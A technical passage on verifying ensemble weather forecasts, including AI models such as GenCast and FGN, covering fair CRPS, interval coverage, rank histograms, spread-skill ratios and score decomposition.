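Milder forms of dependence also distort the score. Suppose a system creates members in pairs, placed at equal random distances above and below the mean. Each member on its own follows the correct normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the two are 1.60 apart on average, compared with 1.13 for independent draws. The pair's fair CRPS averages 0.33, well below the true distribution's 0.56. Leutbecher noted in 2017 that ECMWF's method of generating members did not fully meet the conditions for fair scores.

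Ferro found that fair scores for dependent members exist only for some kinds of dependence. One exists for yes-or-no events if every pair of members has the same known correlation. It stops being fair if the evaluator estimates that correlation from the ensemble being tested, which is usually the only way to get it.

The fair CRPS assumes that members are independent draws, which explains why some AI developers report the standard CRPS instead. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on the fair CRPS with two members but evaluated it with the standard CRPS. Their 56-member ensemble takes exactly 14 members from each of four networks. If each member's network were chosen at random, two members would share a network 25% of the time. With the fixed quota they share one 24% of the time, so they are slightly further apart on average than independent draws, and the fair CRPS would come out slightly too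 low. Price and colleagues chose the standard CRPS for GenCast because its members start from a limited set of ECMWF starting states. A larger ensemble would have to reuse those states, so the fair CRPS could not correctly predict the score of an unlimited ensemble.

The choice between the fair and standard CRPS makes little difference for ensembles this large. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports the fair CRPS for an AI ensemble built much like FGN's, with 17 members from each of three models. Using the standard CRPS instead changes its headline skill by at most 0.56 percentage points.

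### Corrections that use the ensemble's own mean

The independence condition matters much more for post-processing, in which a statistical model corrects an ensemble after the forecast has run. Many such methods shift each member in relation to the ensemble mean, so every corrected member depends on all the others.

Roberts worked out the consequences for a simple case. On each occasion there is a predictable signal with variance σₛ². The members and the observation each add their own independent noise with variance α² (unrelated to the α of the almost fair score), so the raw ensemble is perfectly reliable. The correction multiplies the ensemble mean by b and each member's deviation from the mean by c. A reliable ensemble needs no correction, so b and c should both be 1. For N members, the values that minimise the expected fair CRPS are instead

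b = Nσₛ² / (Nσₛ² + α²)

c = N / √((N − 1)(N − 2)) × σₑ/α

where σₑ² = α²σₛ²/(Nσₛ² + α²) + α² is the variance of the corrected mean's error.

With nine members and signal and noise variances both equal to 1, b = 9/10 = 0.9. The error variance is 1/10 + 1 = 1.1, so σₑ = 1.049. The other factor in c is 9/√56 = 1.203, so c is about 1.26. The correction shrinks the mean by 10% and stretches the deviations by about 26%.

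Shrinking the mean is reasonable because the average of nine members contains some random noise. The stretching comes from a flaw in the score. Each member is part of its own ensemble's mean, so its deviation from that mean has only 8/9 of the variance of an independent draw. Stretching the deviations therefore moves the members away from the observation less than it should, while the distances between members, which the score subtracts, grow by the full stretching factor.

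After adjusting for ensemble size, the corrected ensemble's spread is 1.27 times its error, but its expected fair CRPS falls from 0.564 to 0.554, an apparent improvement of 2%. Applying the same b and c to a very large ensemble gives a score of 0.575, which is 2% worse than no correction. The effect is larger for smaller ensembles. With three members, the formula stretches the deviations by a factor of 2.37, and with two it has no solution.

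Training on the standard CRPS does not solve the problem. For nine members it gives the same b of 0.9 and a c of 0.995, so the spread matches the error, but the members vary too little from one occasion to the next. Their total variance is 11% below that of the observations.

Roberts found the same pattern in PoET, a neural network for post-processing forecasts. Its transformer lets each member use information from all the others. Roberts trained it with the fair CRPS to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature up to six weeks ahead, using past forecasts that began between 1959 and 2017. With nine training members, its fair CRPS appeared slightly lower than an alternative design's, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. With three training members, the fair CRPS was much lower still, but the spread was 2.8 times the error, and both were about ten times as large as in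 the raw forecasts.

Roberts then applied the nine-member version to 100-member forecasts for 24 start dates. The nine-member scores for departures from the normal temperature, which exclude the benefit of correcting constant biases, had appeared to show a clear gain from the second week to the sixth. But the 100-member scores were worse than those of the uncorrected forecasts.

The alternative design corrects each member separately, using that member's forecasts for other weeks, so the members stay independent. Roberts got nearly the same results whether the design was trained on three or nine members and whether it was tested on nine or 100. Its spread closely matched its error. Most of its benefit came from removing constant biases, and Roberts presents it as a proof of concept. Roberts advises anyone who reports a CRPS for post-processed ensembles to check reliability separately.

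### Intervals from a finite ensemble are too narrow

The number of members also affects coverage. Even for a perfect ensemble, the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles, estimated in the usual way, contains the observation less than 90% of the time.

The reason is again that the observation is equally likely to fall in any of the M + 1 gaps around the members. The usual method, which is the default in NumPy and R, sorts the members and interpolates linearly between neighbours. It puts the 5% quantile at position 1 + 0.05(M − 1) in the sorted list and the 95% quantile at position 1 + 0.95(M − 1). With 25 members, these positions are 2.2 and 23.8. The interval spans 21.6 of the 26 gaps, so it covers about 83% of outcomes. In general, the coverage is

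0.9 × (M − 1)/(M + 1)

The formula gives 87% for 56 members, the size of the FGN ensemble. It assumes that probability is spread evenly between neighbouring members, but for a normal distribution with 25 or more members it is accurate to within about half a percentage point. Coverage of 83% with 25 members is therefore not evidence of overconfidence.

One remedy is to put the quantiles at positions 0.05(M + 1) and 0.95(M + 1) instead, which restores 90% coverage under the same assumption. With 25 members, these positions are 1.3 and 24.7. The method requires at least 19 members, because with fewer the 5% quantile would lie below the lowest member.

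Even when intervals have the correct coverage on average, the coverage of individual intervals can vary a lot. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives, for prediction intervals in general, that the probability below the k-th lowest of M independent draws follows a beta distribution. The interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest of 25 members contains 85% of the probability on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between ensembles.

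The coverage formula can help separate the effect of ensemble size from a fault in the model. *PathFM* (2026), a general time-series forecasting model, gained 4 percentage points of coverage on its 80% intervals when its developers raised the number of samples from 32 to 1,024. If they computed the intervals by linear interpolation, a perfect model would gain 4.7 points, so ensemble size can account for the whole gain. But with 512 samples, the model's 90% intervals covered only 86.5% of outcomes, while a perfect model's would cover 89.6%. This 3-point gap is probably due to overconfidence in the model itself.

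## What do rank histograms and the spread-skill ratio show, and what do they miss?

Coverage tests one interval at a time, while a rank histogram tests all the gaps between an ensemble's members together. The spread-skill ratio compares the ensemble's typical width with its typical error. Developers of AI weather models report both the histogram and the ratio, usually as evidence that an ensemble has the right amount of spread.

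### Where the truth falls among the members

To build a rank histogram, an evaluator sorts the M members of each forecast from lowest to highest, finds which of the M + 1 possible ranks the true value has among them, and counts how often each rank occurs across all cases. If the members are 18, 20 and 23 degrees and the truth is 21, the truth has rank 3 out of 4. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, all ranks are equally likely and the bars are level, apart from chance variation.

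Rank histograms need a rule for ties between the observation and ensemble members. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, define the rank as one plus the number of members at or below the observation. This works for temperature, where exact ties are rare, but it can mislead for rainfall. If every member and every observation is zero throughout a dry season, the observation gets the top rank each day, as if the forecasts were always too low. The usual remedy is to choose at random among the ranks that the tie allows. If six of ten members are dry and the day is dry, the observation gets a rank from 1 to 7, each equally likely.

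When a forecast is a full distribution F instead of a set of members, the counterpart of the rank is the probability integral transform, F(y), which is the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome y. If y comes from F, it falls below the forecast's 10% quantile 10% of the time, below the 20% quantile 20% of the time, and so on. F(y) is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its histogram is flat. When a forecast gives a single value a positive probability, the evaluator again draws at random. For example, if the forecast chance of a dry day is 60% and the day is dry, the transform is a random number between 0 and 0.6. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses this histogram, with 1,000 bins, to compare methods for forecasting sunlight.

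The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the forecast. The table shows the share of outcomes that fall in three parts of the forecast distribution when the true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each part should contain 10% of outcomes.

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle tenth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation of 0.5 | 26% | 5% | 26% | U |
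| Standard deviation of 2 | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% | Dome |
| Mean too low by 0.5 | 4% | 9% | 22% | Slope |

Forecasters usually read a U-shaped rank histogram as a sign of too little spread, because the truth often falls outside the range of the ensemble members, and a dome-shaped one as a sign of too much. They read a slope as bias. If the truth falls in the high ranks too often, the forecasts are too low.

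A flat rank histogram does not show how sharp a forecast is, and even the climatological forecaster has one. *Rank Histogram*, a tutorial for the scores software library, compares a climatological forecaster with four miscalibrated ones, all of which have a better CRPS.

### When is a histogram flat enough?

Chance alone makes the bars uneven. The standard check is a chi-square test. If Oᵢ is the count in bin i and E is the count expected in each bin, the test statistic is

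χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − E)² / E

For a reliable ensemble and independent cases, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with M degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. Suppose a ten-member ensemble has 1,100 cases, so E is 100. If the two outer bins contain 120 cases each and the other nine bins split the rest equally, χ² is 9.8. The 5% threshold is 18.3, so the U shape could easily be chance. With 135 cases in each outer bin, χ² is 29.9, and the evaluator can reject flatness.

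Too few bins in a rank histogram can hide real faults, and too many make the counts noisy. With 50 members and 361 cases, each of the 51 bins should contain about seven cases, but chance typically shifts the count by more than a third of that. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, finds that merging ranks into fewer bins is often better, especially when there are few observations.

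A harder problem is that weather persists, so the ranks on neighbouring days are related. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, simulated forecasts and observations from the same process, with a correlation of 0.7 from one time step to the next. One histogram from 1,000 steps had a clear slope, which an evaluator would normally read as bias. Twenty repetitions showed that the slope was an extreme chance result. Real weather can't be rerun, so the researchers resampled whole seasons of data to see how much each bar might vary.

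The alternative is to adjust the test. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, modified the chi-square test to account for correlated ranks. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) tests for uniformity as observations arrive. It used the first 366 station observations to estimate the histogram's shape, then rejected uniformity for ECMWF's raw ensemble after a few more. The raw forecasts have strong biases and spread errors relative to station observations. Observation errors can cause part of any such mismatch, because they push the observed value towards the outer ranks.

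### Why spread should match the error of the mean

Suppose that on a given day the members and the truth are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The truth differs from μ with variance σ². The average of the M members also misses μ, with variance σ²/M. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

(1 + 1/M) σ²

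The error is therefore as large as the spread of the distribution, plus a small contribution from the finite number of members. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* derives this result and a matching one for the ensemble's variance. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by M gives a variance with expected value (1 − 1/M)σ², because the members lie closer to their own mean than to μ. Dividing by M − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of σ².

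To compute the spread-skill ratio, evaluators divide the square root of the average ensemble variance by the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean. They then multiply the result by a factor that gives a reliable ensemble a ratio of 1. The factor depends on how they computed the variance.

| Members | Factor if the variance divides by M − 1: √((M + 1)/M) | Factor if it divides by M: √((M + 1)/(M − 1)) |
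|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Price and colleagues use the first version for GenCast, and *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the second. The two versions always give the same ratio, but mixing them gives a different one. Many software libraries, including NumPy, divide by M by default when computing variance. Combining that variance with the first factor gives a reliable ten-member ensemble a ratio of 0.95 instead of 1.

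Leutbecher considers the corrections for ensemble size negligible for about 50 members and necessary for 20 or fewer. He revisits a comparison of ten-member ensembles from the Canadian, American and European (ECMWF) centres in May and June 2002. All three had too much spread at first and too little later. Once he allows for ensemble size, ECMWF's later lack of spread looks fairly moderate.

### The same name for different formulas

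Other papers define the ratio differently. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* does not adjust the spread, but subtracts the sampling contribution, S²/M, from the squared error, where S² is the average ensemble variance. Asch and colleagues do the same. Both versions give 1 for a reliable ensemble but otherwise differ. For a ten-member ensemble with an uncorrected ratio of 0.6, Price and colleagues' formula gives 0.63 and the subtraction gives 0.61. If the uncorrected ratio is 1.5, they give 1.57 and 1.70. Some studies use no correction, or report error divided by spread, so that too little spread gives a number above 1.

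The spread-skill ratio also depends on whether the evaluator averages the ensemble variances before or after taking the square root. In the earlier example, the true standard deviation is 1 on half of all days and 0.25 on the other half. A perfect, very large ensemble then has an average variance of 0.53, and the square root of that, 0.73, equals the root-mean-square error, so the ratio is 1. If the evaluator averages the standard deviations instead, the spread is 0.625 and the perfect ensemble appears to have a ratio of 0.86.

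Pooling over regions can also hide faults. If one region has an ensemble variance of 4 and a squared error of 3, and another of equal size has a variance of 1 and a squared error of 2, their separate spread-skill ratios are 1.15 and 0.71, but the pooled ratio is 1.

Forecasters express predictions for weeks or months ahead as anomalies, or departures from normal conditions. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, show that estimating normal conditions from a limited number of past years distorts the spread-skill ratio even for a perfectly reliable ensemble. For instance, an error in the estimated normal of the observations adds to the error of the ensemble mean but leaves the spread unchanged.

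Bias also lowers the ratio, because it adds to the error but not to the spread. An ensemble with a correct standard deviation of 1 and a constant bias of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.89. This is one reason to look at the rank histogram as well. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports rank histograms for an AI ensemble. One day ahead, the two outer bins together hold 3.1% to 5.5% of cases, depending on the variable, compared with an ideal of about 4%. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow, the highest rank holds 3.6% and the lowest 1.7%. The paper attributes this tilt to a small error in the mean rather than to a lack of spread.

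### How errors cancel

The rank histogram pools cases, so errors on different days can cancel out. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms. His construction mixes forecasts that have opposite biases with forecasts that have too much spread. Suppose the truth is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third of the forecasts are 0.5 too low, a third are 0.5 too high, and the rest have the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3. The biased forecasts put the truth in the outer ranks too often, and the wide ones put it in the middle ranks too often. Combined, the lowest, middle and highest tenths of the histogram each contain about 10% of outcomes, as they would for a reliable ensemble. The spread-skill ratio is 1.03, close to the ideal value of 1, although every forecast is wrong.

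The same mechanism can also make an ensemble appear to lack variability when it does not. Hamill notes that a U-shaped rank histogram can come from conditional bias, a bias that depends on the weather situation.

Dirkson and Buehner examined this systematically, using the joint distribution of the truth and the members over many cases at one place and lead time. In their analysis, σₓ² is the variance of a member across all those cases, and σᵧ² is the variance of the truth. These climatological variances describe how much the weather varies from case to case, whereas spread describes how much the members differ within one case. The correlation between two members is r, and the correlation between a member and the truth is R. Exchangeability requires equal climatological means, σₓ² = σᵧ² and r = R. These three conditions describe exchangeability only up to second order, meaning in terms of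 means, variances and correlations.

The average variance within the ensemble is σₓ²(1 − r), so it depends on both the climatological variance and the correlation between members. Write C for the covariance between two members and K for the covariance between a member and the truth. After the correction for ensemble size, the expected difference between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the mean is

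(σₓ² − σᵧ²) − 2(C − K) − (mean bias)²

If the three conditions hold, each part is zero. But nonzero parts can also sum to zero in infinitely many ways. For example, an ensemble whose members vary too much can pass if they also covary too strongly with each other.

Dirkson and Buehner simulated three ensembles of this kind, each with 50 members and 100,000 cases. The members and truth were jointly normal, with a true variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between each member and the truth.

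| Experiment | Mean bias | Member variance | Covariance between members | Covariance with the truth | Sum of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.09 − 0 − 0.09 = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 3 − 3 − 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.4 + 0.4 − 0 = 0 |

Spread matches error in all three experiments. The rank histogram reveals the problem in the first, where it is both sloped and domed, but it is flat in the other two.

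The second experiment is more surprising, because its members have four times the true climatological variance. Its forecasts are bad. In a very large ensemble, the truth is on average 0.55 times the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.13 around that value, while the members have a standard deviation of 0.84 around the ensemble mean. When the mean is 0, the truth is almost always near the centre of the ensemble. When the mean is 2, the truth is usually about 1.1, around the 14th percentile of the members. When the mean is 4, the truth is usually around the 2nd percentile. The truth is nearly always among the members closest to normal conditions.

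The histogram is still flat because it depends only on the gap between the truth and the ensemble mean, relative to the spread. Over all days, that gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.84, the same distribution as the gap between a member and the mean. Large negative gaps on very warm days, small gaps on ordinary days and large positive gaps on very cold days combine to give this distribution.

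These forecasts would mislead a user who relies on them for extremes, because about 21% of the members exceed a value that the truth exceeds on 5% of days. In the third experiment, where the members vary too little, only 1.7% exceed it. Dirkson and Buehner's reliability diagrams reveal these faults. They then tested a wide range of variances and correlations and found a curve of combinations that produce false passes. The rank histogram and the reliability part of the CRPS missed the faults along the same curve.

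### A case from an operational ensemble

Dirkson and Buehner looked for this pattern in the global ensemble of Environment and Climate Change Canada, which has 20 members and a grid spacing of about 25 km. They took five-day forecasts of temperature at 925 hPa, several hundred metres above sea level, over North America from 12 July to 12 September. As the reference truth, they used the centre's own analysis, which is its estimate of the actual state. To separate spread from bias, they removed the mean bias from the error before comparing it with the spread.

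Over the southeastern United States, the forecast temperatures varied substantially more from day to day than the analysis did. The members also covaried too strongly, which roughly offset the excess variability, so the difference between spread and error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters would normally read this as nearly perfect spread. After Dirkson and Buehner removed the mean bias, the rank histogram was approximately flat. Yet the ensemble still forecast temperatures above the 95th percentile too often, and when the ensemble mean was far from normal, the analysis often fell among the least extreme members.

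The same balance appeared off the coast of British Columbia and in parts of Canada west of Greenland. These results show that the cancellation can occur in an operational system, but one two-month summer period is too little to tell how common the problem is. In other regions, at other levels and for other variables, the errors in variance and covariance tended to have the same sign.

### The inflation trap

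A misleading failure can be more harmful than a misleading pass because it can prompt developers to make a bad ensemble worse rather than leave it as it is. Dirkson and Buehner revisit a simulation studied by Marzban and colleagues in which the members have a climatological variance of 4, the truth has a variance of 1, and all correlations are 0.9.

The ensemble variance is 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4. The covariance is 3.6 between two members and 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 1.8 between a member and the truth, so the squared error of the mean of a very large ensemble is 3.6 + 1 − 2 × 1.8 = 1. The spread-skill ratio is √0.4 = 0.63 and the rank histogram is U-shaped, and both indicate that the ensemble has too little spread.

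The usual response is inflation, which means adding spread. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to every member raises the ensemble variance to 1, which gives a ratio of 1 and a flat histogram. But the noise doesn't correct the underlying error, which is that every member exaggerates departures from normal by a factor of two. Halving the departures corrects it and reduces the spread.

| Version | Member variance | Spread | Error of the mean | Ratio | Expected CRPS | Members above the true 95th percentile |
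|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.587 | 21% |
| Noise added | 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.564 | 22% |
| Departures halved | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.178 | 5% |

Inflation lowers the CRPS slightly, to exactly that of climatology. The forecasts then look calibrated on both the rank histogram and the spread-skill ratio but have no skill, even though the original members contained a lot of information about the weather. Halving the departures recovers that information and cuts the CRPS by 70%.

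The trap matters because many centres tune their ensembles by comparing spread with error. *HRRRCast* (2025), an AI model for detailed regional forecasts, has an average ratio of about 0.6. Its developers conclude that the spread is too small and plan to perturb the initial conditions and add noise during sampling. They may be right, since the spread comes solely from the diffusion model's own noise and omits uncertainty in the starting state. But the simulated ensemble above also has a ratio of 0.6, so the ratio alone cannot show that they are. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (Yang, Briant and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a ratio closer to 1 as better when comparing faster versions of GenCast.

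Dirkson and Buehner also tested how well the labels "too much spread" and "too little spread" hold in general. They computed the correction that would make each simulated ensemble reliable and checked whether it widened or narrowed the spread. When spread exceeded error, the correction always narrowed the ensemble, so "too much spread" was generally accurate. When spread was below error, the correction widened some ensembles and narrowed others. "Too little spread" was dependable only if the members had the right climatological variance, or if they varied too little and correlated too strongly with each other.

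Researchers interpret the rank histogram differently. In an earlier version of their paper, Marzban and colleagues recommended abandoning it. They withdrew that advice after Daniel Wilks showed that the histogram correctly measures dispersion within the ensemble, and concluded that evaluators need a separate check of climatological variance. Wilks called the ensemble in this example underdispersed because the truth falls outside it too often. Dirkson and Buehner reject the label because more spread would not make the ensemble reliable. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "underdispersed", but a developer deciding what to change needs Dirkson and Buehner's definition.

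### Checking the three conditions directly

Dirkson and Buehner propose a mean-variance-predictability decomposition, which computes three differences at each place and lead time: between the climatological means, between the climatological variances, and between the two correlations (r − R). Reporting these differences separately keeps them from cancelling.

| Ensemble | Mean | Variance | r − R | Spread-skill ratio |
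|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 0 | +3.0 | −0.075 | 1.00 |
| Inflation example, original | 0 | +3.0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Inflation example, noise added | 0 | +3.6 | −0.057 | 1.00 |
| Inflation example, departures halved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the original inflation example, the check shows that the problem is the variance. Adding the noise makes two numbers worse, so a developer would know that the intervention had failed. When the reference is an observation, the evaluator must first subtract the variance of the observation error.

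A quantile-quantile plot is a simple graphical alternative for the climatological part. It plots the sorted forecast values against the sorted observations over all cases, and the points follow the diagonal if the two have the same long-run distribution. Marzban and colleagues recommend it alongside the rank histogram. They applied both to 48-hour forecasts from a ten-member ensemble at 90 American weather stations over 19 years. At some stations the members varied too much or too little, and at others the shapes of the distributions differed.

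The mean-variance-predictability check fully describes reliability only if the members and the truth are jointly normal, which is a poor assumption for rainfall. It also assumes that the differences stay constant over the test period. Because it averages over days, it does not show whether the spread is right on each kind of day. In the example with settled and unsettled days, an ensemble with the correct mean could issue a standard deviation of 0.73 every day. All three numbers would be zero and the spread-skill ratio would be 1, but the spread would be almost three times too large on settled days and about a quarter too small on unsettled ones.

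### Sorting the cases by situation

A reliable ensemble should have a flat rank histogram within every group of cases that a forecaster could have identified in advance. Evaluators can therefore group the cases by weather situation and draw a separate histogram, called a stratified rank histogram, for each group. The groups might be based on an earlier observation or a separate forecast.

Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*, found that sorting forecasts by the ensemble's own mean distorts the histograms of reliable ensembles. For example, if an ensemble has one member, drawn from the same normal distribution as the truth, the truth is below the member half the time over all days. But on days when the member is above average, it is partly high by chance, and the truth is below it 75% of the time, so the evaluator would see a bias that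 does not exist. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue avoid this by sorting on the average of all the members and the observation together. The truth counts the same as any member in that average, so the average gives no clue about which value is the truth.

They also developed a test that allows for correlated ranks. With 50 members and three groups there are 153 counts, and the test would need more than 11,000 covariances between them. So they reduced each histogram to two numbers, one for its slope and one for its U shape, which leaves six numbers. They then used the fact that the ranks of a reliable five-day forecast are uncorrelated beyond five days.

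Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue applied the test to ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts at six European stations over four winters, with 361 days per station. They first adjusted the forecasts for station height and for the difference between a grid cell and a point.

| Station | All cases together | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Salla, Finland | Forecasts too warm | Too warm only in cold conditions |
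| Sankt Peter-Ording, Germany | Passes (p = 7%) | Passes (p above 10%) |
| Cork, Ireland | Dome, suggesting too much spread | Mainly in warm conditions |
| Beauvais, France | Passes (p = 23%) | Fails (p about 1%): too cold in warm conditions |
| Slatina, Romania | U, suggesting too little spread | Too cold in light wind, slightly too warm otherwise |
| Monte Real, Portugal | Forecasts too cold | Too cold at all wind speeds |

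At Slatina, opposite biases produce a U-shaped histogram, as Hamill warned can happen. Adding spread to the forecasts there would not correct those biases. The evidence for Beauvais is weaker. When the forecasts were grouped by wind speed instead of temperature, they passed with a p-value of 15%. Even if the forecasts at all six stations were reliable and the 12 tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 1% about one time in nine.

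### Sorting the cases by spread

If an ensemble's spread carries information, days with a large spread should tend to have large errors. The correlation between spread and error is hard to interpret, however. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not have a high correlation. Each error is a single random draw, so a day with a wide distribution can have a small error by chance. They expect a stronger correlation where the spread varies more from day to day.

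Even for a perfect, very large ensemble, the correlation between spread and absolute error depends on how much the spread varies from day to day. If the true standard deviation is 0.25 on half of the days and 1 on the others, the correlation is 0.56. If the two values are 0.9 and 1.1, it is only 0.13. In *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship*, Hopson criticises the correlation because it depends on the weather itself as well as on the ensemble's reliability. He suggests asking first whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble.

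The better approach is to group cases by spread and compare the average ensemble variance in each group with the average squared error. Averaging is necessary because errors vary widely even among cases with the same spread, as *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) stresses. When the two averages are plotted against each other, the points for a reliable, very large ensemble follow the diagonal. The ensemble that issues the same standard deviation every day fails because its spread does not vary with the error.

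A finite ensemble flattens this curve for the same reason that it flattens a reliability diagram. Some cases have a large spread only because a few members happened to land far apart, and their errors are smaller than the spread suggests. Spaeth and Roberts derive the slope that a reliable ensemble should have:

slope = variance of the true σ² across cases / (variance of the true σ² across cases + sampling variance of the ensemble's estimate)

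In one of their simulations, the true variance averages 1 and differs from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.26. For normal distributions, the formula then gives these slopes:

| Members | Slope for a reliable ensemble |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 0.89 |

Adding forecast cases does not remove the flattening, which depends on the number of members and on how much the true variance changes. An evaluator who expects a slope of 1 would wrongly conclude that the spread of a 51-member ensemble gives little indication of when its forecasts are uncertain. Spaeth and Roberts show how to estimate the expected slope from the members alone, without observations, for ensembles of at least four members. The flattening was substantial in ECMWF's forecasts of temperature several weeks ahead. The evaluator should compare the observed slope with the estimated one and treat only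 the difference as a fault in the ensemble.

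## How much does the CRPS say about calibration?

An unreliable ensemble can pass both the rank histogram and the spread-skill ratio, and a good CRPS doesn't guarantee calibration either. The CRPS is a proper score, so it penalizes miscalibration, but it also rewards information about the weather, and a small gain in information can outweigh a large error in spread.

### The cost of a wrong spread

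Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation s, and the forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of r × s. The expected score is then

CRPS = (s/√π) × [√(2(1 + r²)) − r]

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, derive a more general formula that also covers biased forecasts. The bracket equals 1 when the spread is right (r = 1), and any excess over 1 is the penalty for a wrong spread.

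| Forecast spread relative to the truth (r) | Rise in expected CRPS | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 1.25 | 1.4% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 5.0% | 99% |

At r = 0.8, the 90% interval misses the outcome 19% of the time instead of 10%, but the CRPS is only 1% worse. Shrinking a perfect ensemble from 50 members to 25 worsens its standard CRPS by about 2%.

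The CRPS reacts weakly to errors in spread because it is lowest at r = 1 and therefore nearly flat around that point. Close to it, the bracket is about 1 + (r − 1)²/4, so a 10% error in spread raises the score by 0.25%. Coverage is not flat there and falls by about a third of a percentage point for each 1% of missing spread. The CRPS is proportional to s, which for a real ensemble is the typical error of its mean. Cutting that error by just over 1% offsets the effect of a 20% shortfall in spread on the score.

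The CRPS also improves only slightly when a forecaster knows which days are more uncertain. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.8 on half of all days and 1.2 on the others. A forecaster who issues a standard deviation of 1.0 every day scores only 1% worse than one who issues the correct value each day.

Asch and colleagues found that the CRPS also responds weakly to calibration in real forecasts. They adjusted the intervals of GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM over time, widening them after misses and narrowing them after hits. Average coverage moved almost exactly to its target, while the CRPS hardly changed.

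The CRPS responds strongly to errors in spread only when they are large. *Xaurora* (2026) reports that rescaling the members of an AI ensemble to increase their spread improved the CRPS by up to 15%. The gain was largest for near-surface temperature at short lead times, where the shortfall in spread was greatest. If spread was the only fault, the formula implies that a 15% gain corresponds to an original spread of only about 30% of the error. Training on the CRPS does not guarantee the right spread either. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a CRPS-trained ensemble still had too little spread for radar reflectivity and rainfall, although it did better than a diffusion model on most variables.

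### Why a score changed

The CRPS combines several properties of a forecast, so a change in the score does not show which of them changed. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, approximate the score from three quantities: the standard deviation of the ensemble mean's error, the ratio of spread to that error, and the bias. They found that the approximation works well for medium-range forecasts of variables above the surface. An evaluator can then vary one quantity at a time to see how much the score changes.

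In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden test their method on an upgrade of ECMWF's forecasting system. The new version's five-day forecasts of tropical temperature at 250 hPa, about 10 km up, had a CRPS several percent worse than the old version's. They attribute 86% of the change to bias, 14% to larger errors of the ensemble mean and less than 0.1% to spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees, but it was already about as large as the standard deviation of the error.

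Leutbecher and Haiden also warn that bias distorts the tuning of ensemble spread. A biased ensemble gets its best CRPS with too much spread, because the extra width partly compensates for the bias. If the bias equals the standard deviation of the error, the best spread is about 1.47 times that standard deviation. If a user then removes the bias, the 90% intervals cover more than 98% of outcomes. They recommend that developers also look at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts when they tune the spread.

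### Three parts of the score

Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts in 1973, and the same recipe works for the CRPS. The evaluator computes three averages over the same cases:

- S, the score of the original forecasts
- S_c, the score after recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that actually follows such forecasts
- S_r, the score of a reference that issues the distribution of all observed outcomes every time

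Miscalibration is S − S_c, the amount that recalibration gains. Discrimination is S_r − S_c, the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the reference. Uncertainty is S_r, which depends only on the weather. Therefore

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the toy atmosphere, the split separates two forecasters whom the CRPS ranks as equal.

| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
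|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Climatological | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Issues the expected temperature as a single number | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.798 |

Recalibration would turn the forecaster who issues a single number into the ideal one, but it would not change the climatological forecasts at all.

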